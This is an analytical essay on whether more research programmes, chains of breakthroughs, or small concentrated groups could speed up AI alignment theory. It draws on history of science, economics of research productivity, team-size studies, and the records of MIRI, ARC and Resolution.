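If the minimum is 20 years, ten programmes cut the wait from 30 years to 21, and another ninety cut it by less than one more year. So the disagreement between Soares and his critics is mostly about the minimum, $m$. History gives only upper limits on it. Einstein finished general relativity in eight years, so its minimum was at most eight, and the minimum for the Weil conjectures was at most 25. We can't infer the minimum for a theory of minds from either figure.

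The table also assumes that every programme eventually succeeds, whereas several of Soares's readers expect most to lead nowhere. If they are right, extra programmes are more valuable. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of being on a workable path. With ten programmes, the chance that at least one is workable is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, and with fifty it is 92%. So even if the minimum is 30 years, new leaders can make success much more likely, though not sooner.

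These figures depend on the programmes being independent. If fifty programme leaders have all read the same few essays, they may all make the same mistake. People also have to recognise the right answer. Suppose a hundred groups each finish a theory and five are correct. If nobody can safely test the theories on a superintelligence, the groups may be no nearer to agreement than when they began.

Soares raises another difficulty, which is that the first generation may be unable to see the workable paths at all. Later researchers may find them only by studying why the early attempts failed. If the field needs three rounds, and each round takes an average of 30 years, a single programme per round would take 90 years. Ten programmes per round with a 20-year minimum would take 63. Extra leaders would save 27 years, and the total would still be most of a lifetime. (These sums assume that every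 round takes equally long, although early results might make later rounds faster.)

Some readers think that alignment researchers fail to build on each other's work partly out of bad habit. In most academic fields, journals reject work that ignores what others have done. Alignment researchers often publish on forums, where readers reward original ideas, and many enjoy inventing their own version of a concept more than learning somebody else's. Another reader wondered what an elementary textbook written by all the leading alignment researchers would contain, and thought it a bad sign if their insights didn't build on each other at least a little. The field could change its habits, but that would help less if the main cause is that nobody yet knows which concepts are right.

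### Can people divide the serial part?

In a forum discussion about how to speed up serial theory, the simplest suggestion was to relieve the theorist of every other task, including cooking and mowing the lawn. This works because a "serial year" is a year of a person's ordinary working life. If a theorist spends half her working time on teaching, grant applications and administration, freeing her from these could cut a 25-year piece of work to about twelve and a half years. It can't save much more than that, and it would save almost nothing for a researcher who already spends nearly all her time on research, as Grothendieck did.

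Another suggestion was to have experts on call, so that a theorist who needs unfamiliar mathematics can ask someone instead of spending months on textbooks. Grossmann helped Einstein in this way, and Serre helped Grothendieck for years. Neither could have known in advance that he would be the right person to ask, but a funder could cheaply pay for tutors in many subjects.

Pairing theorists with each other is harder. A contributor who had worked in academia guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same general topic have a 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a view of a new problem and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs, so at those odds the chance of at least one good match is between 4% and 20%, which could explain why Soares's attempts failed. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the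 number of people. Fifty researchers form 1,225 pairs, which would contain between one and six good matches on average. If the guess is roughly right, a field that doesn't stack when it is tiny might begin to when it is a few times larger, provided that people meet enough of their colleagues to find the right one.

The same contributor proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that about 1% would succeed. A hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would be almost certain of one. But each team would have to do all the serial work itself, so the first success would still take as long as the shortest workable path. A thousand teams would also need 4,000 people, more than twice the roughly 1,800 who seem to work in the field today.

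## Could a few early breakthroughs make the rest come faster?

Soares's four serial pieces of work, at 25 years each, add up to a century only if the later pieces take as long as the first. Early results might supply concepts and tools that shorten the later work. In a chain of breakthroughs, each result makes the next quicker or more likely. Two simple models can only illustrate how much difference a chain could make, because nobody has measured their inputs for alignment research.

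Suppose that the first of four steps takes 25 years and that each later step takes $r$ times as long as the one before. The total time in years is

$$25\,(1 + r + r^2 + r^3).$$

If each step takes as long as the last ($r = 1$), the total is 100 years. If each step takes half as long as the last ($r = 0.5$), the total is about 47 years. If the easy results come first and each step takes 30% longer than the last ($r = 1.3$), it is about 155 years.

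A chain can't shorten the wait for its first step. At $r = 0.5$, the first step takes 25 of the 47 years, so the total would still be 25 years even if all the later steps took no time. A chain that hasn't started yet is therefore no help to someone who expects superintelligence in five years.

The other model is about whether a chain keeps going at all. In a small atomic pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether minds have a similar critical size. He guessed that most people produce less than one new idea for each idea they hear.

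For research, let $m$ be the average number of further results that each result leads to. If $m$ is below 1, every chain dies out. At $m = 0.8$, for example, a chain contains five results on average. If $m$ is above 1, a chain may go on indefinitely, but it can still die early if its first few results happen to inspire nothing. Suppose the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent chance events. The probability $s$ that one result starts a lasting chain then satisfies

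$$s = 1 - e^{-ms}.$$

| Average successors ($m$) | Lasting chain from one result | From at least one of three independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 93% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 99% |

Small changes in $m$ matter most when it is close to 1. Soares's complaint that alignment researchers don't stack is in effect a claim that $m$ is low. It might rise if more people read and understood each other's results, much as it rises in a larger pile, which loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

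A lasting chain can still be slow. If $m = 1.5$ and each round of results takes five years, the tenth round contains 58 results on average but arrives after 50 years. The chain could also produce a branch of mathematics that doesn't help with alignment.

### Two fast chains and one that stalled

Computability, the theory of what a mechanical procedure can work out, developed quickly in the 1930s. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any statement of formal logic is valid. In 1931 Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, if its axioms can be listed mechanically, leaves some statements undecided. He did this by coding statements and proofs as whole numbers. Turing learned of Gödel's work from lectures in Cambridge in 1935, then coded computing machines as numbers too, so that one machine could read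 the description of another. In 1936 he used this to prove that the procedure Hilbert and Ackermann wanted doesn't exist.

Alonzo Church had just proved the same thing in a different way. By 1937 logicians had shown that the definitions of a computable function proposed by Church, Turing and Gödel all cover the same functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing's paper can be regarded as the foundation of computer science.

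Turing's 1936 paper came only five years after Gödel's, but Gödel could draw on half a century of formal logic, which Gottlob Frege had put on a modern footing in 1879. Progress also slowed after Turing. In 1900 Hilbert had asked for a method of telling whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists in 1970, 34 years after Turing's paper.

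Quantum mechanics moved even faster. Werner Heisenberg published the first version in 1925, and within months Max Born, Pascual Jordan and Paul Dirac had helped turn it into a general theory. In January 1926 Wolfgang Pauli used it to calculate the energy levels of hydrogen, and Erwin Schrödinger derived the same levels from a wave equation that looked very different. Schrödinger soon argued that the two theories were equivalent, and Born explained that the waves give probabilities. In 1927 Heisenberg found the uncertainty principle, and Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the theory to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind.

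This burst also followed a long preparation. Max Planck had introduced the quantum in 1900, and by the early 1920s physicists were stuck, because their patched-up theory worked for hydrogen but failed for helium. After 1927 they got stuck again. When they combined quantum mechanics with electromagnetism, many calculations gave infinite answers, and they did not learn to handle these infinities properly until the late 1940s.

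Early successes in symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence by giving computers explicit symbols and rules, did not lead to a lasting series of breakthroughs. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange toy blocks in a simulated world, but nobody managed to extend it much beyond blocks.

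One reason was that the number of possibilities a program had to search grew exponentially with the number of steps. If each step offers ten choices, a four-step problem has 10,000 possible solutions and a twenty-step problem has $10^{20}$. A computer that checked a million a second would finish the first in a hundredth of a second and the second in about three million years. Progress on small problems was therefore very weak evidence that a program could solve large ones.

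Computability and quantum mechanics shared three advantages. Researchers agreed on enough concepts to recognise a right answer. In 1926 physicists could agree on what quantum mechanics predicted for hydrogen, even though they still argue about what the theory means. Researchers could also check results quickly, because logicians could read a proof in days and spectroscopists had been measuring hydrogen's light for decades. Both fields also already had problems to work on, such as Hilbert's in logic and the helium atom in physics.

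Symbolic AI also had ready problems and quick checks, since a program either proved a theorem or didn't. But these were toy problems. A world of blocks leaves out most of what makes the real world difficult, whereas hydrogen is a real atom. So a field also needs some reason to think success on its easy cases will carry over to the hard ones. Three cases chosen because their outcomes are famous can't show how often this happens.

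Agent foundations researchers are still looking for the right mathematical objects, so their field looks more like physics before 1925 than after. It could be three years from a breakthrough, as physics was in 1922, or much further away, as logic was long before Frege. People working in those fields at the time had no reliable way to tell how close they were.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

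Economists have found many fields in which each advance seems to need more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the pace of progress in various industries with the number of researchers behind it. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The magazine Asterisk summarises some of the paper's other results. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort has risen twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing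 at the same rate.

The chip figures for 1971 to 2014 imply that each doubling needed about 14% more work than the one before, so $r$ would be 1.14 for a team of constant size. If Soares's four pieces followed the same pattern, they would take 123 years instead of 100.

However, this treats every doubling as one step. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the number of transistors on a chip was growing more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. For the same history of chips, researchers became 18 times less productive if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number.

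A standard equation in growth theory shows how both can be true. Let $A$ be the level a technology has reached and $H$ the number of researchers. The amount of progress per year is

$$\dot{A} = \delta H A^{1-\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. When growth is steady, $\beta$ is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. Each time the number of transistors doubles, then, a researcher adds $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, times as many transistors a year as before. To keep the percentage growth constant, the researcher would have to add twice as many. Past progress helped chip designers, but less than they needed to keep up an exponential pace.

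The economy as a whole looks worse. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by a little over 5% a year, and income per person has grown by about 2%, so $\beta$ is above 2. When $\beta$ is above 1, each researcher adds less every year, even in absolute terms.

Bloom and his co-authors replied to Guzey and colleagues that ideas have no natural unit, which is why they measured exponential growth. They asked whether anyone believes that it took as many researchers to advance chips in 1975 as in 2005. This is a good defence of their claim about growth, but alignment has to reach a particular goal, whether or not it grows exponentially, and nobody knows what counts as one step towards that goal.

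Other economists doubt that the supply of ideas is the problem. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. They followed American firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen, by about 50% according to Asterisk, though the data are too variable to be sure of any increase. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, roughly tripled per dollar. Fort and colleagues found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has held steady, but growth from other causes has weakened. Asterisk attributes this to markets that no longer reward the most productive firms. Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues admit, and a theory of minds could not be patented.

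Part of the decline may also come from changes in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the profession expanded and drew in people less suited to it. This would lower output per researcher even if ideas were as easy to find as ever, and the effect would fade once the profession stopped expanding. Alignment research has grown very fast, so a fall in its output per person wouldn't be good evidence that its problems have become harder.

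All this evidence comes from established industries and whole economies. Bloom has said that progress in any one area obviously slows eventually, and that what matters is whether enough new areas open up. Quantum mechanics fits this pattern, since its first two years were much more productive than most of the next twenty. The 18-fold figure is a reason to expect a high $r$ late in a chain, but it is weak evidence about a field that may not have begun one.

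### What did logical induction and natural latents lead to?

*Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, presents one of the best-known results in agent foundations, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement in a formal language and keeps revising it. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The prices have to be good enough that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits.

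Suppose the algorithm kept pricing shares in statements such as "the trillionth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could profit by repeatedly selling these shares, because only about one in ten pays out. To stop this, the algorithm has to lower its price to about ten cents, and it learns to do so long before it could calculate the digits. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, which is difficult because beliefs of this kind easily lead to paradoxes. The paper shows that it comes to trust its own future prices too, which is some progress on the problem of how a system can trust a more capable successor.

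These guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the idea from beliefs to decisions. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the original idea the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, and proposes a way to bet on statements that no finite amount of checking could settle.

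So logical induction has successors, but they have come slowly, and AI companies don't use any of them to align their models. Benson-Tilsen, who helped write the original paper, thinks logical induction has little value for alignment. If he is right, its $m$ for alignment is low, however many papers cite it.

If an AI system's concept of a patient doesn't match ours, it is hard to give the system aims that involve patients. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which a concept in one mind is sure to have a translation in another.

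If you split 20,000 flips of a biased coin into two halves, either half is enough to estimate the coin's bias to within about one percentage point. Once you know the bias, seeing the first half doesn't help you predict the second. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent, meaning that you can recover it from either part of the data and it explains everything the parts have in common. Two observers who each saw only one half would arrive at nearly the same estimate. With only ten flips in each half, their estimates could easily differ by 20 percentage points.

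The paper proves that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be determined with certainty from each part of the data, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Most interesting examples are only approximate, and many sets of data have no natural latent at all. Follow-up work has mostly concerned when natural latents exist and how errors build up in the approximate case. Nobody has yet used them to identify a large AI model's goals. But the paper is little more than a year old, and the step from Gödel's work to Turing's took longer than that.

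### A theory that waited for its use

Singular learning theory has had more practical successors, and it began outside alignment research. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s, using a geometry theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. Textbook statistics usually assumes that exactly one setting of a model's numbers fits the data best. This assumption fails for neural networks, because many different settings can produce the same behaviour.

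Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a \times b$, and the right output is always zero. The network is perfect whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, so its perfect settings form a cross instead of a single point. If you pick $a$ and $b$ at random between −1 and 1, the error $(ab)^2$ is below 1 in 10,000 about 5.6% of the time. For an ordinary model with error $a^2 + b^2$, which has only one perfect setting, the error is that low about 0.008% of the time. Watanabe showed that Bayesian learning, which weighs every setting by how well it fits, favours solutions surrounded by more settings that fit almost as well. His "learning coefficient" measures how extensive those surrounding settings are.

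In 2023 Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and others published a practical way to estimate a local version of this coefficient in real networks. A year later Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide the training of small language models into stages, and found that the models developed new abilities in some of them. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023, is now trying to turn the theory into tools for understanding larger models.

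The gaps in this chain get shorter, from about 35 years to about 25 and then to one. We would expect this pattern if $r$ were low, but anyone who picks the steps afterwards can find one like it. The chain also shows a flaw in the branching model. An unused neutron is soon lost, but Hironaka's theorem was still available when Watanabe needed it, so a line of research that seems dead may still become useful later.

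The theory may still not lead to alignment. Watanabe's results are about Bayesian learning, and companies train their models by gradient descent, which only partly resembles it. Researchers could also know when a network forms a new structure without knowing what goals it has learned.

### Why did ARC speed up in 2025?

Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that its theory made faster progress in 2025 than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He thinks this is mostly because ARC chose a more specific goal. It had been looking for ways to estimate mathematical quantities by reasoning about their structure, but had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. Then it adopted the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimate to do at least as well as random sampling.

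ARC could now check an idea by testing it against sampling or by proving a theorem. ARC also had a series of problems to work on under the new standard. The first was to estimate how much of a high-dimensional space lies on the right side of many random boundaries. ARC solved this with Hermite polynomials, a family of curves suited to bell-shaped data, and extended the method to random logic formulas and random matrices. It then turned to networks with random weights, and by late 2025 it had a sketch of a proof and a method that worked in experiments.

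The full proof followed in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The method takes a statistical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and works out how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It again uses Hermite polynomials, and ARC had published the basic approach in 2022. For high enough accuracy, the method takes roughly $1/n$ of the time sampling needs, where $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer and the number of layers stays fixed. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It does especially well on rare events, and ARC wants to use it for those.

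Michael Winer, another researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a "flywheel" in which working on concrete problems clarifies the larger aim, which then helps researchers find better problems. For example, ARC used to think it might have to accept some of a network's knowledge as a brute fact, such as a chess program valuing a queen at nine pawns. This was worrying because ARC could have used the same excuse to leave "the model tells the truth" unexplained. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, so any failure to do so will be obvious.

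The new problems are also easier to share. Winer says that ARC can give one academic the problem of transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and another the problem of Turing machines. ARC and the competition site AIcrowd have opened a public contest in which entrants receive a network's weights and compete to estimate its behaviour with little computing. Entrants don't need a view on superintelligence to take part. If $m$ depends on how many people can build on a result, sharing problems this way is an easy way to raise it.

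This is the best evidence that early breakthroughs in alignment theory can speed up later ones, but it is a researcher's judgement of his own group over about a year. The solved problems are also easier because a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no aims to hide. ARC doesn't expect its method for random networks to work even on a simple two-layer network whose second layer has been trained, because the statistics it leaves out may then be the important ones. Random networks could be a simple case that leads to a broader theory, as the hydrogen atom was in physics, or a toy problem whose solutions don't carry over, as the blocks world was in early AI. Winer expects good toy examples of learned structure to be a huge win, and says that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

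## Do small, concentrated research groups improve the odds?

ARC's theory sped up in a small organisation that had just settled on one goal, which might suggest that alignment needs more small, concentrated groups. Such groups combine three properties that can occur separately: few people, people in one place, and money concentrated on one programme. Two mathematicians who write to each other from different continents are a small group, but they aren't in one place. The Manhattan Project concentrated its money on a single aim while employing more than 100,000 people at sites across the United States. A foundation that makes a hundred small grants may support only small groups without concentrating its money on any one programme. Most of the statistical evidence concerns the number of people, measured as the number of authors on a paper.

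### Do small teams make more disruptive discoveries?

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to see whether later researchers treated each one as a replacement for earlier work or an addition to it. The version that Nature published in 2019 covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

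They used citations to measure this. For a given paper, let $N_F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite it along with at least one of its references, and $N_R$ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The disruption index is

$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only the references, $D$ is 0.4, which suggests that the new paper displaced earlier work. If instead 20 cite only the new paper and 60 cite both, $D$ is −0.4, which suggests that the new paper developed earlier work.

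Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell with each extra team member. From one member to fifty, it dropped by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also built on older and less popular work, and waited longer for recognition. Part of the gap in disruption arises because small and large teams do different kinds of science, but nearly two thirds of the gap remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for the papers' topics.

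"Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology" reports that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from several large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, applicants may write cautious ones to please them, or a team may feel bound to the plan that won the grant. Whatever the reason, the result should worry anyone who funds small alignment groups, because they could pay for small teams without getting more original work.

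Critics then attacked the index itself. A long reference list pushes a paper's $D$ down because it gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references alongside the paper. Larger teams tend to cite more. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports a regression on 7.8 million articles in which the effect of team size was no bigger than noise. With controls for citation habits, disruption rose with team size.

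In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tested how much the link between team size and disruption depends on the analyst's choices. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on one set of about 108,000 papers, varying the definition of disruption, the years of citations they counted and the controls. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38, with no significant difference in the other 60. They concluded that larger teams are less disruptive, but that the difference may be too small to matter in practice.

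The argument restarted in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). Huang and Xie deleted references at random until papers by teams of every size had similar reference lists, and disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the index separates Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index does. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades.

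Lin, Yang and Wu replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), objecting that the new index rates almost every important paper as disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, made from sodium atoms soon after another group had made one from rubidium. The sodium work extended that discovery and won a share of a Nobel Prize. The old index gives the paper −0.55 and the new one gives it +0.61.

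The cause is arithmetical. Suppose a paper with 1,000 citations refers to an obscure one with 100. Even if everybody who cited the obscure paper also cited the new one, the new paper's score against it would be

$$\frac{900 - 100}{1{,}000} = 0.8.$$

Most reference lists contain many obscure papers, which raises the average for any heavily cited paper. Larger teams collect more citations, so their scores on the new index could rise for that reason alone. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by larger teams were more likely to fall in the lowest 5% of $D$, where papers most strongly develop earlier work. This doesn't show that small teams write more of the papers at the other end of the scale, where a new theory of minds would presumably belong.

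The effect of team size looks small, and researchers still disagree about its direction. Even if they agreed, it would be a poor guide to alignment, because the number of authors on a paper isn't the size of an organisation, and an institute with eighty staff could publish only two-author papers.

### When a whole field grows

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied the size of fields instead of teams, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields where researchers publish many papers each year, the same papers remain the most cited. Scientists in those fields struggle to get new work published, read or cited unless it refers to well-known papers, because readers with too much to read can't consider each new idea on its merits. In the paper's supplementary information, they concede that they can't rule out the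 passage of time as the cause. A field might settle around its best ideas as it ages, and attract more people because those ideas are good.

Alignment has perhaps 1,800 researchers, and agent foundations has far fewer, so neither field is in much danger yet of producing so many papers that new ideas are overlooked. If that changes, keeping teams small won't prevent the problem, because a thousand researchers can produce too many papers as easily in pairs as in teams of a hundred.

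New fields tend to start small. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* covers 1.5 million preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, and reports that small teams of early-career researchers were typical of a field's early stages. But this may only mean that few people work on a subject before it has a name, and that nobody will yet fund a large team.

### Bell Labs and the Cambridge laboratory

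Advocates of concentrated research usually cite famous laboratories. At Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, physicists invented the transistor in 1947 and Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge grew out of a small unit that Max Perutz and John Kendrew started in 1947. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA there in 1953, and the laboratory's scientists have won about a dozen Nobel Prizes.

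Of the two laboratories, only the Cambridge unit was small. Bell Labs had thousands of employees and spread its money over many subjects, because as a monopoly it could wait decades for results. However, a small group inside it invented the transistor, and Shannon worked mostly alone. At Cambridge, Watson and Crick relied on X-ray images that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling had made at King's College London, so the unit's success also depended on work done elsewhere.

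Research at Cambridge wasn't always quick either. Perutz took 22 years, from 1937 to 1959, to find the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, even though the unit gave him good colleagues and patient funding. If a theory of minds contains a step like that, even the best laboratory may not be able to shorten it enough.

We also hear much less about the concentrated groups that failed. In 1982 Japan brought together about forty young researchers at one Tokyo institute to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The project ran for ten years and cost roughly $400 million, but ordinary computers overtook its machines.

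Small groups could account for most great discoveries simply because there are more of them. If 1% of research groups did something famous, whatever their size, a world with 1,000 small groups and 100 large ones would produce, on average, ten famous small groups and one famous large one. A laboratory's record may also reflect the talent of the people it hired. Bell Labs could hire almost anyone it wanted, and some of those people would have made discoveries wherever they worked. Nobody has ever assigned scientists to laboratories at random to separate the effect of the laboratory from that of talent.

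### MIRI's unpublished programme

Alignment has had one serious trial of a small group concentrating on a single line of theory. MIRI started it in 2017, and *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explains the reasoning behind it. By early 2020 MIRI had a research team of about twenty, and it spent a little over $7.4 million that year on all its work.

MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", its term for learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old, Soares wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but by the age of twenty he could think about infinity properly, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out the concepts. MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas such as optimisation and aiming a system at a goal. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions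 and looked for new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to how companies train neural networks.

Soares also argued that this kind of progress regularly comes from small communities, and spreads fast once the concepts make sense. He thought the work of stating the alignment problem precisely probably had to be done in sequence, because some confusions can't be resolved until others have been. MIRI therefore had little reason to recruit a wide following early.

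MIRI decided to keep most results private unless someone had a specific reason to release them. One reason was that half-formed ideas take time to explain and wouldn't help outsiders much. Another was that an insight into optimisation might help companies build more capable AI. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding whole areas of thought because of this risk, and they said they thought more freely when everybody in the room knew that nothing would leave it. Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, outsiders could give less feedback, and donors would struggle to judge the work. On balance he expected a significant gain in speed, and he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

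Soares's historical example supports small groups much better than it supports the policy of secrecy. Michael Faraday had deep intuitions about electricity and magnetism that he couldn't put into equations, and James Clerk Maxwell later did. Soares compares MIRI's unfinished ideas to Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore. But Faraday also published his research for decades, and Maxwell learned from it.

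Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They also felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began exploring new directions.

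Outsiders can't choose between Soares's three explanations either, because they have never seen most of the research. A failed theory is useful mainly for what later researchers can learn from it, so this matters more than it would for a failed product. MIRI's staff could learn from the failed research, but a student who entered the field in 2021 had very little of it to study.

When MIRI's Berkeley office closed during the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to shared houses in quieter areas. They reported surprisingly large benefits, including faster coordination, shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. The biggest change was to give up on the 2017 programme. This is only their impression of one unusual year, but it suggests that living and working together can help a group notice that it is failing, which is valuable when time is short.

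MIRI also considered hosting researchers who took different approaches and could learn from each other. Six years later, other researchers founded an organisation based on that plan.

### Sequent's bet on scale

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus founded Sequent in June 2026 and later renamed it Resolution. They planned to have 40–80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if the early work went well. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in guaranteed funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

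The founders' main argument is that different lines of theory can fill each other's gaps. Singular learning theory might help developers decide when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, might supply that aim. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Even if the best strategy in the debate is safe, this helps only if training leads the systems to adopt it, and learning theorists would need to find out whether it will.

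Resolution says that if separate organisations share ideas every six months, and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will get very few cycles. Three years would allow six. How much a shared office would help depends on how long each research step takes. Suppose two groups take turns building on each other's results. If a step takes one month, they can complete 36 steps in three years if they talk every day, but only six if they meet every six months. If a step takes three months, the figures are twelve and six. If it takes two years, they complete one step either way.

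Resolution's argument works for research that moves in weeks, such as experiments on small networks or proofs of well-stated conjectures. It applies much less to the slow conceptual work that makes people talk about a century, because the delay there is in the thinking. Separate organisations also don't have to wait six months to exchange ideas. Grossmann answered Einstein's question the next day, though they worked in different departments.

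The founders also have more practical reasons for wanting a large organisation. Resolution wants the best AI models to do much of its research, but AI companies may share them only with organisations that have strong security, which is expensive for each small group to build alone. A big donor can also fund one large organisation more easily than many small ones.

Resolution will give a handful of research directors substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring, to keep the virtues of small teams. All of them will report to Geoffrey Irving. This structure could greatly reduce the need for coordination. Eighty people form 3,160 possible pairs, but if they work in five divisions of sixteen and only the directors deal with each other, the number of pairs who need to keep in touch falls to 610. A strict version of this would also cut off the unplanned conversations between fields that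 the founders are counting on, so they will have to compromise. The staff will also be spread out, with a main office in Berkeley and some researchers working from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

Resolution's founders plan to stay independent of the AI companies. They think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and they want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles. Jack Clark welcomed this in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic. But Resolution depends on one funder for now, which could limit its independence.

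Resolution's founders acknowledge that its hiring may worsen the field's shortage of experienced researchers who could help to found new teams. It doesn't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. Those are often the people who start new fields, so someone else will have to find them a place.

### Christiano's return to ARC

Paul Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director to pursue a single research agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the agenda rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if training can produce a capable network, a similar search could explain it. ARC expects to grow rapidly and is hiring a chief of staff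 and someone to lead its use of AI tools.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks very few other options compete with it.

A concentrated research programme is much safer to fund if it can fail quickly and in public. ARC's agenda differs from MIRI's programme in both respects, and these differences matter more than headcount. ARC publishes its central conjecture, so outsiders can try to refute it. If the agenda fails, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months, whereas MIRI took about three years to abandon its programme. A field with six years left could try two approaches in a row at MIRI's pace and six at the pace Christiano hopes for.

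### One programme or many?

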